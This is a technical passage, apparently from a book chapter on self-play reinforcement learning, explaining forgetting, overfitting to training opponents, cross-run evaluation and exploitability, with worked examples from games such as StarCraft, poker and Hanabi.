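Prioritized sampling can make forgetting much easier to see in a training curve. In the earlier example, the agent's average win rate against 20 frozen opponents rose from 80% to 82.7%, although it had forgotten how to beat one of them. With a weighting of $(1-x)^2$, the forgotten opponent takes up 63% of the training games, and the win rate in training drops from 80% to 44%. The developer can see the drop, and the agent gets the practice it needs to relearn how to beat that opponent.

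In a strongly cyclic game, a falling curve can mean that training is working. In fictitious self-play, each new agent is a best response to a uniform mixture of all earlier ones. In two-player zero-sum games, this mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium.

The disc game shows what happens along the way. Its margin formula is linear in the opponent's coordinates, so playing a random past agent gives the same average result as playing one agent at the average of all their positions. The best response to that average is on the rim, a quarter turn clockwise from it. Each new agent's position is therefore at right angles to the sum of the earlier ones. If the first agent is on the rim too, Pythagoras's theorem makes the sum of $n$ positions $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the disc's radius, and the average is $1/\sqrt{n}$ times the radius. With a squared radius of 0.5, as before, the next agent's win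 rate against the pool is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}.$$

The new agent's win rate against the pool is 75% with four agents in the pool, 60% with 25 and 55% with 100. Because the new agent is the best response to the pool, the excess over 50% is exactly how exploitable the pool's mixture of agents is. As the curve falls towards 50%, the mixture approaches the equilibrium.

The latest agent, however, does not converge. It keeps moving around the rim of the circle, though more and more slowly, and a best response beats it every time. The 101st agent wins 55% of its games against the pool but practically none against the 59th, which the 72nd beat almost every time. To benefit from the convergence, a developer has to keep the whole pool and pick an agent from it at random for each game.

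When an agent trains against a pool of earlier versions, a checkpoint table still measures forgetting correctly, because its opponents are frozen. But the agent has practiced against many of those opponents, so beating them is weaker evidence that it would beat others.

### Results from sumo wrestling and StarCraft

Bansal and colleagues tested four values of $\delta$ on simulated sumo wrestlers with either a humanoid or a four-legged "ant" body. Agents trained with different values then wrestled one another. Each result is an average over 30 points in training, with 800 games at each. The table gives the share of games that agents trained with each value won and lost against the other three groups. The rest were draws.

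| Training opponents | Humanoid won | Humanoid lost | Ant won | Ant lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Newest fifth of the run | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Newer half | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole run | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Agents trained by naive self-play won the fewest games with both bodies, but the best alternative differed between the two. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this is because an untrained ant is still a decent opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid can't stand up and loses within a few steps, so agents learn little from playing early humanoids. Humanoids that trained against opponents from the whole run lost as often as those from naive self-play, so old opponents help only if they still pose some challenge.

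Vinyals and colleagues measured strength and forgetting separately. They trained StarCraft agents under four rules in a simplified setting with one map, one of the game's three races and 10 billion training steps. To measure strength, they calculated an Elo rating from 11,000 games per agent against a separate set of test agents, including 17 that followed particular strategies and 40 early agents from AlphaStar's full training. To measure forgetting, they took the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged it over the run.

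| Training opponents | Test Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions, equally likely | 1,143 | 69% |
| All past versions, prioritized | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half prioritized | 1,540 | 71% |

High Elo did not always go with forgetting. Naive self-play had a high rating and forgot the most, but the half-and-half mixture had the highest rating and also the best record against its own earlier versions. The two methods are only 21 Elo points apart. The paper's formula, which uses $e$ where the usual Elo formula has 10, predicts that the mixture would win about 51% of games between them. A developer who looked only at the ratings would think the agents equally good and miss a difference of 25 percentage points in their worst results.

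The two methods that trained only against past versions hardly forgot anything, but their ratings were hundreds of points lower. Vinyals and colleagues point out that uniform sampling wastes many games on opponents that lose almost every time. These methods might have caught up with more training.

The forgetting in this experiment was fairly mild. A lowest win rate of 46% means that naive self-play typically lost slightly more games than it won against its most difficult past version. It may also have had few past versions to face, since the full system saved a main agent every 2 billion steps, and at that rate a 10-billion-step run would produce only about five. The paper gives a single value per method, so the 21-point Elo difference may be noise, but the difference in forgetting is probably too large to be noise.

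AlphaStar's full training run also shows little forgetting among the main agents. At each point in the run, the Nash equilibrium over all players so far put most of its weight on recent ones. Vinyals and colleagues also counted cycles of three agents in which each beats the next at least 70% of the time. Among players of one race, they found about 3 million cycles with at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone.

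Only some of the players were main agents, so fewer cycles were possible among them, but this probably explains only part of the difference. If a tenth of the players were main agents, about one in a thousand groups of three would consist entirely of main agents, which would give about 3,000 cycles at the overall rate. StarCraft thus contained many cycles, and training apparently kept the main agents out of most of them.

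### Newer evidence for and against broad pools

*ShuttleArena*, a study of simulated badminton, supports using a broad pool. Agents first trained for 3 million steps against a pool of six checkpoints, with a strong preference for recent ones. Training then either continued the same way or switched to a broader pool. In the broader pool, 70% of the opponents came from throughout the run, with a milder preference for recent ones, 20% were new checkpoints, and 10% were hand-written players, up from 5%.

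The average rating over five seeds leveled off at around 3 million steps with the narrow pool but kept rising until somewhere between 5 and 6 million with the broader one. A developer who saw only the narrow-pool curve might have concluded that the agent had reached its limit, when it needed different opponents. Individual seeds varied considerably, but five seeds are still better evidence than a comparison of single runs.

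It is less clear why the broader pool helped. The switch also doubled the share of hand-written players, which may account for some of the gain. And the ratings come from matches against checkpoints like those in the broader pool, so they may partly reflect practice against similar opponents.

Even with the broader pool, win rates remained uneven in the one run that *ShuttleArena* tabulates. The table shows how checkpoints performed against 30 opponents, one from every 200,000 steps. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but in some parts of the table they do worse than the overall trend would suggest. The average rating is smooth even though results depend on the particular opponent.

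Experiments with a card game point the other way. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained agents for a four-player game in which the first player to get rid of all their cards wins. Training was short, at 320,000 games per agent, and took between 7 and 13 hours on a laptop. The agents learned from games against their current selves, against saved checkpoints, or only against a hand-written program called Smart. Patwa then tested each agent in 1,000 games against three copies of a fixed opponent, so an average player would win 25%. The results for PPO were:

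| Training opponents | Against random players | Against Greedy | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Saved checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

The agent trained against its current self did best even against Smart, the only opponent the third agent had practiced against. Patwa's explanation is that a fixed opponent produces a narrow range of situations, while old checkpoints make mistakes the agent has already learned to exploit. Current opponents stay close to the agent's own level, so it learns from more of the games.

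Training against the current self has only a small advantage over training against checkpoints, with each of the three differences at most about one and a half standard errors. It also did best with a second learning algorithm, which estimates the value of each move from final scores. Checkpoints came last there, about 4 to 6 points behind. These results suggest that a pool of old checkpoints can be a poor use of a small training budget, but each comes from a single training run. The study also doesn't show how much any agent forgot, because none played its own past versions.

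A wind-power study found that an agent that forgets can still be the most robust. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that turns two simulated turbines to get more power from them. A second learning agent, the adversary, tried to mislead the controller by falsifying its sensor readings. The controller and adversary are separate learners with different roles, but the choice of past opponents raises the same issue as in self-play.

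Quick and colleagues compared three methods. In the first, an "arms race", each new controller trained only against the newest adversary. In the second, each new controller trained against all earlier adversaries and ordinary random sensor noise, sampled uniformly. In the third, the controller and adversary learned at the same time.

The arms race led to clear forgetting. Its sixth controller did badly with random noise, and its ninth did badly with accurate sensors. Controllers from the pool did best with accurate sensors for most of the run, but they also lost this ability after the eighth iteration. The pool apparently didn't include games with accurate sensors, so training didn't maintain that skill.

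Yet when the researchers tested the best controller from each method against the best adversaries, the seventh controller from the arms race did best. In its worst case, it produced 7.9% more power than turbines that simply faced the wind. A controller trained only with random noise produced 39% less in its worst case. Later training made the arms-race controllers worse in some conditions, so a developer who kept only the last one could have missed the best.

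This is weak evidence that the arms race is the better method in general. The researchers chose the best controllers by their results against the same set of adversaries used in the final test, which favors methods whose controllers vary a lot. They also warn that results differ greatly between seeds and would almost certainly change with other seeds.

### Beating one's own past and beating others

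An agent trained against earlier versions may be weaker than one trained without them, even when the method works as intended. In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano compared two ways of evolving robots that chase or flee from each other. In the first, each generation competed only against the other population's previous champion. In the second, it also faced earlier champions, an approach known as a hall of fame.

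Miconi and Channon report that with a hall of fame, newer robots beat their ancestors' opponents more reliably. But in some conditions, these robots lost to robots that had evolved without a hall of fame. Miconi and Channon conclude that the hall of fame made progress steadier but also more limited.

One plausible reason is that a hall of fame penalizes new strategies that lose to any of the old champions. Suppose a robot discovers a way of moving that beats all current opponents and would beat most robots from other runs, but loses to several old champions. Without a hall of fame, selection favors the new strategy, and later generations can refine it. With a hall of fame, a slightly improved version of the old strategy may score better and replace the new one, so the population keeps what it has learned but explores less.

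The StarCraft comparison fits this pattern: agents trained only against past versions had good records against their own history but the lowest ratings against outsiders. The Connect Four experiment does too, since the agents trained against their full history looked stronger in the checkpoint table but lost to PSRO's agents. A developer could not have identified the stronger agent in any of these cases by comparing the agents' records against their own past versions.

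AlphaStar's designers therefore added opponents that were not earlier versions of the main agents. The half-and-half mixture had a test rating of 1,540. The rating rose to 1,693 when they added exploiters that trained against the main agents, and to 1,824 when they also added exploiters that trained against every past player.

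## Overfitting to the opponents met in training

An agent can keep every skill it has learned and still play badly against a newcomer. Let $M$ be the set of opponents the agent met in training, $U$ a comparable set it never met, and $w(j)$ its win rate against opponent $j$. The size of its opponent overfitting is the gap

$$G = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M} w(j) - \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{k \in U} w(k).$$

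An agent that wins 80% of its games against $M$ and 55% against $U$ has a gap of 25 percentage points. The same problem occurs in ordinary machine learning when a model does better on its training examples than on new ones.

The two sets of opponents have to be similar in strength, because a gap can also arise when one set is stronger. *SocialGym* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, playing the werewolves in Werewolf, wins 89% of games against other language models but only 37% against copies of itself. The comparison uses existing models and involves no self-play training, so the gap isn't evidence of overfitting. The copies are probably better villagers than the average model in the tournament.

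### What overfitting is not

Forgetting is measured by comparing two versions of an agent against the same opponent, and overfitting by comparing one agent's results against two sets of opponents. Either can occur without the other. When the agent circles in the disc game, its results against some old checkpoints fall by up to 80 points. But it averages 50% both against the checkpoints from a full lap and against agents it never met that are spread evenly around the same circle, so its overfitting gap is zero. An agent may also show no forgetting in a checkpoint table and still lose to most players from outside the run.

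Overfitting also differs from deliberately exploiting a weak opponent. Always playing paper is the best response to someone who favors rock, and if that person is the only opponent the developer cares about, it doesn't matter that this strategy loses to scissors. The same strategy is overfitting if the developer wanted an agent that could play well against anyone. Some agents identify their opponent during a match, so they can exploit a weak player and return to safe play against a strong one.

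A low score against new opponents can also mean that the agent learned little. In the Big 2 experiments, Patwa trained a PPO agent only against the Smart program. Even against Smart, it did worse than both PPO self-play agents, so its weakness was not limited to new opponents.

### Why the training curve can't show the gap

A training curve is an average over games against $M$, so it contains no information about the second term of $G$. Two agents may have the same curve, both reaching 80%, while one wins 78% of its games against new opponents and the other wins 50%. Overfitting may make a curve rise faster, because an agent that learns its opponents' habits wins more games against them.

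Self-play keeps supplying new opponents, but the newest checkpoint is about the least informative new opponent a developer could choose for testing the agent. It is a slightly altered copy of the agent, with the same habits and probably the same gaps in what it has learned.

### Pairing players from separate runs

A second training run is a better source of new opponents. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) used this idea to define a measure called joint-policy correlation in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They studied pairs of agents that learn at the same time, each with its own network and treating the other as part of its environment. These agents can overfit to each other in the same way as agents in self-play, though the setup is not quite self-play.

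The researchers repeat the whole training several times, changing only the random seed. Then they let player 1 from every run play with player 2 from every run, for 100 episodes per pair, and record the total reward of both players. Here is an invented example with three runs:

| | Player 2 from run 1 | Player 2 from run 2 | Player 2 from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from run 1 | 30 | 21 | 18 |
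| Player 1 from run 2 | 24 | 28 | 19 |
| Player 1 from run 3 | 15 | 23 | 32 |

Players on the diagonal trained together, and all the other pairs are strangers. If $D$ is the mean of the diagonal and $O$ the mean of the rest, the proportional loss is

$$\frac{D - O}{D} = \frac{30 - 20}{30} = 33\%.$$

The reward curves of these three runs would end near 30, 28 and 32, and would not show that the players lose a third of their reward against an opponent they did not train with.

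The two averages are comparable because every player appears once on the diagonal and twice off it, so an unusually good player raises both. The difference between the averages is mostly the effect of having trained together.

Lanctot and colleagues applied the measure to three grid games in which each player sees only the area around it. In laser tag, a player who hits the other twice with a light beam scores a point and sends the other back to a starting position. In gathering, players collect apples. In pathfind, both players score when both have reached their destinations. The last column gives the loss for a training method I describe below the table.

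| Game and map | Same run | Different runs | Loss | Loss with a mixture of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% | 6% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.1 | 9.1 | 61% | 13% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% | 15% |
| Gathering | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2% | below 0 |

(For small3, the paper prints losses of 62.5% and 8.2%, but its own scores give 61% and 13%.)

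In laser tag, the loss grew as the maps got larger and the players saw less of them. Players who trained together had probably learned where to expect each other. The other two games showed almost no loss, presumably because a player can do well in them without responding closely to the other player.

The method in the last column is a parallel version of PSRO, which the same paper introduced. It trains ten levels of agents, each against a mixture of opponents from its own level and those below. On the small4 map, this lowered the same-run score from 20.2 to 18.7 but raised the score with players from other runs from 5.7 to 15.9. A developer who compared only same-run scores would have picked the wrong method. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels, as the loss on that map was already down to 25% with three levels and 16% with five.

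### A version for games with a winner and a loser

The formula fails in zero-sum games because the two players' rewards always add up to zero, both on and off the diagonal. Win rates don't help if the game is symmetric. An agent wins 50% of games against its own copy, and the off-diagonal average is also 50% because every win for run 1 against run 2 is a loss for run 2.

A developer can instead test the final agent of each run against the halfway checkpoint of every run. Suppose the final agents win 80% of games against the halfway checkpoint of their own run and 62% against those of other runs. The runs differ only in their seeds, so their halfway checkpoints should be equally strong on average. The 18-point gap measures how far the agents have specialized in beating the opponents from their own run.

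Most of the compute goes into training. Five runs take five times as much as one, which is practical for a small game but hardly for a system like OpenAI Five.

Miconi and Channon made a similar comparison with their block creatures. They took two runs with two populations each and tested 50 champions from each population against the 150 champions from the other three. A third of these opponents came from the champion's own run. They argue that testing a creature only against the population it evolved with confuses the training set with the test set.

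The champions of about generations 110, 340 and 360 from the same population all had perfect records against the same 50 opponents from their own run. In the wider test, the later two beat nearly all 150 opponents, but the earliest did much worse. Most of the 50 opponents it had beaten evolved after it did, so even success against later opponents from the same run was a poor guide to success against unfamiliar opponents.

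Their other comparison is harder to interpret. One population produced several champions with perfect records, while a population in the other run produced none. Yet after about generation 100, all the first population's champions did much worse in the wider test than the second's. The first population's champions may have overfitted to the opponents in their own run, or those opponents may have been weak, which would make a perfect record easy to get. With only two runs, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

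### Losing to an easier opponent

In most games nobody knows the best strategy, so it's hard to tell whether an unfamiliar opponent is stronger or just different. Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* by using a game with a known solution.

An attacker has pieces on a ladder with levels from 0 to $K$ and wins by getting one to the top. Each turn, the attacker divides the pieces into two sets. The defender destroys one set, and every piece in the other moves up a level. With $n_i$ pieces on level $i$, the attacker's potential is

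$$\phi = \sum_{i=0}^{K} n_i\, 2^{-(K-i)}.$$

This is the number of pieces that would reach the top on average if the defender chose at random, since each piece would then have an even chance of surviving each turn. If $\phi$ is below 1, the defender can always win by destroying the set with more potential. The surviving set has at most half the total potential, and moving up a level doubles that set's potential, so the total never rises. A piece at the top would have a potential of 1, so no piece can reach it.

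Raghu and colleagues trained defenders from a starting potential of 0.95 against an optimal attacker, which divides the pieces as evenly as possible. They then tested the defenders against an attacker that divides the pieces unevenly, with only 10% to 40% of the potential in the smaller set. In theory, this attacker is easier to beat. The defenders did well against the optimal attacker, but their performance against the uneven one leveled off significantly lower.

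A possible explanation is that the optimal attacker gives the defender little reason to learn which set is more dangerous. If this attacker splits a potential of 0.95 into two sets of 0.475, the defender can destroy either one and the potential returns to 0.95. If the other attacker splits it into 0.76 and 0.19, destroying the larger set leaves a potential of 0.38, but destroying the smaller one leaves 1.52, from which the attacker can force a win. The researchers also found that trained defenders sometimes did not prefer destroying a set with one piece to destroying an empty one.

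This is overfitting without forgetting, because the defenders had never learned to handle uneven divisions. The researchers plotted results against both attackers during training, and only the curve for the uneven attacker shows the problem. Defenders trained against a learning attacker did noticeably better against the uneven one, averaged over eight seeds, though they had never met it either. A learning attacker makes mistakes and changes its play, which probably exposed these defenders to a wider range of positions.

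### Building a held-out pool

Instead of training several times, a developer can set some opponents aside before training and use them only for testing. This is easiest when a program can generate many opponents. Two poker studies from 2026 show how to do it and what can go wrong.

Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, trained an agent to exploit weak players of Leduc poker, a game with six cards and two betting rounds. They began with an equilibrium strategy and distorted it. Wherever the equilibrium mixes several actions, a generator shifts the log-odds of each action $a$:

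$$\ell'_a = \ell_a + w f(a) + \eta_a.$$

$f$ sets the style (a "maniac" raises too much, an "over-caller" calls too much), $w$ between 0 and 1 sets how extreme it is, and $\eta_a$ is random noise. The researchers generated many candidates, sorted them by exploitability and kept 50 evenly spaced ones for training. The test pool had 12 opponents (six styles at two strengths, with new random seeds) and covered the same range of exploitability.

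The two pools are therefore comparable, but also closely related. The test shows whether the agent can handle new examples of familiar styles, but provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones. Against the held-out opponents, the agent won an average of 0.106 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes) per hand more than an equilibrium player did with the same cards. About two thirds of that margin came from one extremely exploitable maniac, and against a moderate over-caller the agent did 0.171 big blinds per hand worse than the equilibrium player. Caen and colleagues report final results only for the held-out opponents, so their table can't show whether there is a gap between training and held-out performance.

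Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained the agent in *AlphaExploitem* against past versions of itself and a set of hand-written weak players. The agent could use its memory of earlier hands to adapt to an opponent. For Leduc poker, they used 8 weak players in training and held out 12. For Kuhn poker, they used 7 and held out 7. They plotted reward against both the training and held-out weak players throughout training, averaged over eight seeds.

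In Leduc, the two curves rose together and ended at 1.10 big blinds per hand against familiar opponents and 1.16 against new ones. These similar rewards don't rule out overfitting, because the new opponents were worse at poker. The paper gives the most that a best response could win from each opponent, and dividing the agent's average reward by the average maximum helps account for this difference in skill. The same calculation for an equilibrium player, which never trained against either pool, serves as a control.

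| Game | Opponents | Agent's reward | Best response's reward | Agent's share | Equilibrium player's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc | Met | 1.10 | 1.53 | 72% | 27% |
| Leduc | Held out | 1.16 | 1.92 | 60% | 28% |
| Kuhn | Met | 0.38 | 0.41 | 94% | 19% |
| Kuhn | Held out | 0.10 | 0.20 | 49% | 19% |

The equilibrium player gets nearly the same share from both pools, which suggests that shares can be compared between them. The trained agent's share is lower against new opponents than against familiar ones, by 12 points in Leduc and 45 points in Kuhn. Murgoci and colleagues conclude that the agent exploits new opponents as effectively as familiar ones. The raw Leduc rewards support that conclusion, but the shares indicate some overfitting in Leduc and a lot in Kuhn. The agent still did much better than the equilibrium player against new opponents in both games, which means that much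 of what it learned carried over.

The choice of unit also changes the shape of a curve. In Kuhn poker, raw reward against the held-out pool looks flat during training, but reward as a share of the maximum possible rises. The agent was learning to exploit opponents from whom it could win little, so its improvement barely changed the raw reward.

Even these gaps may be too small, because information about the held-out pool can leak into training in several ways:

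- Held-out opponents can be near-copies of training opponents. One of the Leduc training players raises 95% of the time, and a held-out "softer" version raises 75% of the time.
- They can be combinations of training opponents. One held-out Kuhn player alternates every 50 hands between two players from the training pool.
- Developers can use the held-out results to make decisions. Murgoci and colleagues tried four combinations of settings for Kuhn and kept the one with the best held-out reward. With only four candidates the bias is probably small, but it grows with the number of candidates. Caen and colleagues chose their settings using a separate group of opponents, which avoids this.

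A particular danger in self-play is that test opponents may be near-copies of training opponents. If a developer removes every tenth checkpoint from the opponent pool and uses those for testing, the agent will still have trained against the checkpoints just before and after each one.

### Language models trained by self-play

Researchers now also train language models by self-play, usually in the hope of improving their reasoning in general. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had a model play tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game against itself. For comparison, they trained other copies against fixed opponents, including Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. They report these win rates during training:

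| Training step | Trained against Gemini: win rate against Gemini | Self-play: win rate against itself 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues take the rising win rate against Gemini as a sign that the model was exploiting Gemini's fixed habits, and the level win rate against the model's recent self as a sign that self-play kept challenging it. Both readings are possible, but the win rates don't establish either. The win rate against Gemini would also rise if the model were getting better at the games in general, and the self-play win rate would also stay near half if the model had stopped learning.

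Their stronger evidence comes from other tests, in which training against fixed opponents led to smaller gains than self-play. These tests include mathematics and science questions, which measure improvement in reasoning but not overfitting to an opponent.

The self-play model also played against the larger Gemini-2.0-Flash, which it had not faced in training. Its average win rate in the three training games was 47%, compared with 18% before training. The curve of its wins against a recent version of itself stayed level at about 51% and did not show an improvement that large. Some of the gain may have come from learning to give valid answers, because before training the model did worse than random moves in two of the three games.

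Testing against a single new opponent can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues trained three specialists, each on a different game, and tested them on a dice game that none had practiced. All three won between 97% and 99% of their games against Gemini-2.0-Flash. When they played one another, the poker specialist won 92% of its games and the negotiation specialist won 1%. Gemini was evidently too weak at the dice game for the first test to show this difference.

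*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested its self-play models against search programs and equilibrium players, and in harder games than those used in training. A model trained only on tic-tac-toe improved smoothly at that game and at a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, which is good evidence that skills carried over to a new game. But the Hanabi score comes from the model playing with itself, so it doesn't measure how well the model would cooperate with a partner it hasn't trained with. Pairing models from separate runs would test that, and since Hanabi players share their reward, the joint-policy correlation formula would work without changes.

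Plotting results separately for each opponent shows where a change in the average comes from. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested three checkpoints of a language model, trained on a fixed store of game data, in a hiding-and-seeking game against nine simple programs. As the seeker, the model raised its average payoff per match from 3.8 to 4.9 and then 5.5. More than half of that increase came from one program, which repeats a move that won and changes one that lost. Against six programs that try to predict the other player's reasoning, payoffs stayed near zero throughout. Those programs may simply be harder to beat, so this may not be overfitting, but the rising average is a poor guide to how the model would do against them. In games against itself, the seeker's payoff rose from 11.1 to 18.3 and then fell to 2.9, unlike both the rising average and the flat results against the six programs.

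### Which strangers?

An agent may do well against one group of new opponents and badly against another. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents for the card game Exploding Kittens using five recipes, which differed partly in how often the agents played fixed outside opponents instead of copies of themselves. Agents from the recipe that kept outside opponents in training were the hardest for a random player, a rule-based program and two language models to beat. Yet they finished on average 17.7th out of 20 in a playoff against the other trained agents.

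A developer would have chosen this recipe after testing it only against the outsiders, but rejected it after testing it only against other trained agents. The random player was not entirely new to any of the agents, because they had all started by copying networks that had trained against it.

Comparing players across runs can also miss a weakness that every run shares. Lanctot and colleagues' runs differed only in their random seeds, so they all used the same algorithm, network design and rewards. If these lead every run to neglect the same strategy, players from different runs will never use it against one another. The loss may then be zero even if a new opponent using that strategy would win 90% of its games. In the ladder game, ten defenders trained against the optimal attacker could all be weak against uneven divisions, and testing each of them against the optimal attackers from the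 other runs would not reveal this weakness.

Opponents from other sources, such as different algorithms, hand-written programs or human players, are more likely to reveal a shared blind spot, but only when one of them happens to play a strategy that exploits it. A more direct approach is to train an exploiter against the frozen agent.

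## Exploitability and how it is measured

Exploitability measures how an agent performs against the best possible opponent, whether or not anyone has built that opponent. Developers can calculate it exactly in small games and estimate it in large ones, but the estimates can make an agent look less exploitable than it is.

### The formula

For an agent that plays strategy $\pi$ in a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability is

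$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \pi) - v.$$

Here $\sigma$ is any strategy the rules allow, and $u(\sigma,\pi)$ is the opponent's average result per game when it plays $\sigma$ against the agent. The value of the game, $v$, is the opponent's average result when both sides play an equilibrium. Exploitability is never negative, because an opponent can always average at least $v$ by playing an equilibrium strategy.

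Consider again the player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero, and the opponent has three moves to choose from:

| Opponent's move | Against rock (½) | Against paper (¼) | Against scissors (¼) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

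The largest average is 0.25, so that is the player's exploitability. An opponent who mixes moves gets a weighted average of these three results, which can't exceed the largest, so the three calculations cover every possible opponent.

By contrast, a list of test opponents can miss the player's weakness. If the list contains one opponent who always plays rock and one who always plays scissors, the player averages +0.125 per game against them and looks strong. The weakness appears only when someone adds an opponent who plays enough paper.

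Exploitability also limits how badly an agent can do against the checkpoints of its own run. In a game with a value of zero, where a win counts +1 and a loss −1, an exploitability of 0.02 guarantees a win rate of at least 49% against any opponent, including old checkpoints, counting draws as half. The agent may still have lost the ability to beat weak opponents by a wide margin. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always plays paper beats an opponent who always plays rock, but only breaks even on average after learning to mix the three moves evenly.

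The value $v$ matters in games where one seat has an advantage. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) gives the value of Kuhn poker for the first player as −1/18 of a chip per hand, so an opponent who wins that much from the second seat has not exploited anything. A developer can avoid having to know the value by averaging over both seats, as do Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*:

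$$\text{expl}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}.$$

$J$ is the first player's average result, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the agent's strategies in the two seats. The equilibrium values of the two seats cancel because one seat's gain is the other's loss. By this formula, a player who acts at random in Kuhn poker has an exploitability of 11/24, or about 0.46 chips per hand. Some papers instead report NashConv, the sum over the two seats, which is twice the exploitability defined here.

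### Exact best responses in small games

Once the agent is frozen, its opponent faces a single-player problem, which a program can solve completely in a small game. A Kuhn poker player holds one of three cards, can face two situations with each card, and has two actions in each situation, so there are $2^6 = 64$ complete plans per seat. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* tries every plan over the six possible deals.

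In larger games the program works backwards from the end. At each of the opponent's decisions, it weights every card the agent might hold by how likely the agent was to have acted as it did with that card, then picks the action with the highest average payoff. It must pick the same action for all hidden cards that the opponent can't tell apart. Otherwise it would be using knowledge of the agent's hand, and the result would overstate exploitability.

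Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) report in *Approximate Exploitability* that calculating exploitability in Leduc poker takes about 30 microseconds. They trained an agent for 100,000 games with a standard learning algorithm and calculated its NashConv as 4.78. A player who acts at random has a NashConv of 4.74, so the trained agent was slightly worse than random by this measure.

The agent looked much less exploitable in matches. It lost 0.72 per hand to a player extremely close to equilibrium, only 30% of what a best response would have won from it. An equilibrium strategy can't be beaten, but it isn't designed to exploit the opponent's mistakes, so matches against even a nearly perfect player can miss most of an agent's weakness.

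### Naive self-play under an exact test

Kuhn and Leduc poker are tiny games, and doing well in them may depend on getting a few probabilities exactly right. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that calculate exact exploitability in five games with 6 million to 27 million distinguishable situations each, compared with 936 in Leduc. One is Liar's Dice, in which players bid on the total of everyone's hidden dice. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware, because the programs store strategies in a form about a thousand times more compact than the full game tree.

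They used these programs to test the common belief that naive self-play fails in games with hidden information and that developers need methods from game theory instead. They compared seven algorithms. PPO and two close relatives (phasic policy gradient and magnetic mirror descent) trained one network against its current self. Another three were a method based on fictitious play, one based on minimizing regret, and PSRO. The seventh, R-NaD, pulls the agent towards a reference policy that it replaces from time to time.

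The researchers tested each algorithm with 50 combinations of settings in each game, using three seeds per combination. They then reran the best five combinations with ten new seeds, so that the comparison would not depend on lucky runs. In total, they did 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

None of the four specialized methods outperformed PPO and its relatives, and most did much worse. In each of the four board games, PSRO's median exploitability over the 50 combinations was above 0.98, on a scale where 1 means a best response wins every game. Magnetic mirror descent got down to about 0.14 and 0.20 in two of these games.

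The size of the entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, mattered a great deal. Average results were best with values between 0.05 and 0.2, but the PPO defaults in seven popular libraries are between 0 and 0.01. A developer who kept the defaults could easily have concluded that naive self-play does not work. A good player has to stay unpredictable in games like these, so a smooth fall in entropy towards zero would be a bad sign, even though it looks healthy in other games.

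This is the largest comparison of its kind, and it is evidence against a general rule that naive self-play produces exploitable agents. It doesn't show that PPO is always the better choice. Four of the five games are fairly similar, the researchers tested the original PSRO and not its many later variants, and preliminary experiments suggested that every algorithm was still improving after 10 million steps. The researchers also tuned the methods they expected to lose, though they published all the settings and results.

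Here, win rates in matches between the trained agents ranked the algorithms in much the same order as exploitability did, although head-to-head results can mislead in cyclic games.

A follow-up supports part of the finding. In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) suspected that R-NaD had done badly because of how it updates its policy, not because it uses a changing reference. They combined a changing reference with ordinary policy-gradient updates and report exploitability as low as or lower than that of earlier methods in Leduc and two of the hidden-move board games. For no-limit Texas hold'em, which is far too large for exploitability to be calculated exactly, their main result is again the average payoff in matches.

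### Local best response in large poker games

Two-player no-limit hold'em has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, which makes an exact best response impractical to compute. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) introduced local best response, a substitute that takes much less computation. It plays hands against the program being tested and has access to how that program would act with any cards.

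The exploiter starts by treating all the program's possible two-card hands as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would have taken that action with that hand. If half the hands are strong, and the program raises with 90% of the strong ones and 30% of the weak ones, a raise increases the probability of a strong hand from 50% to 75%.

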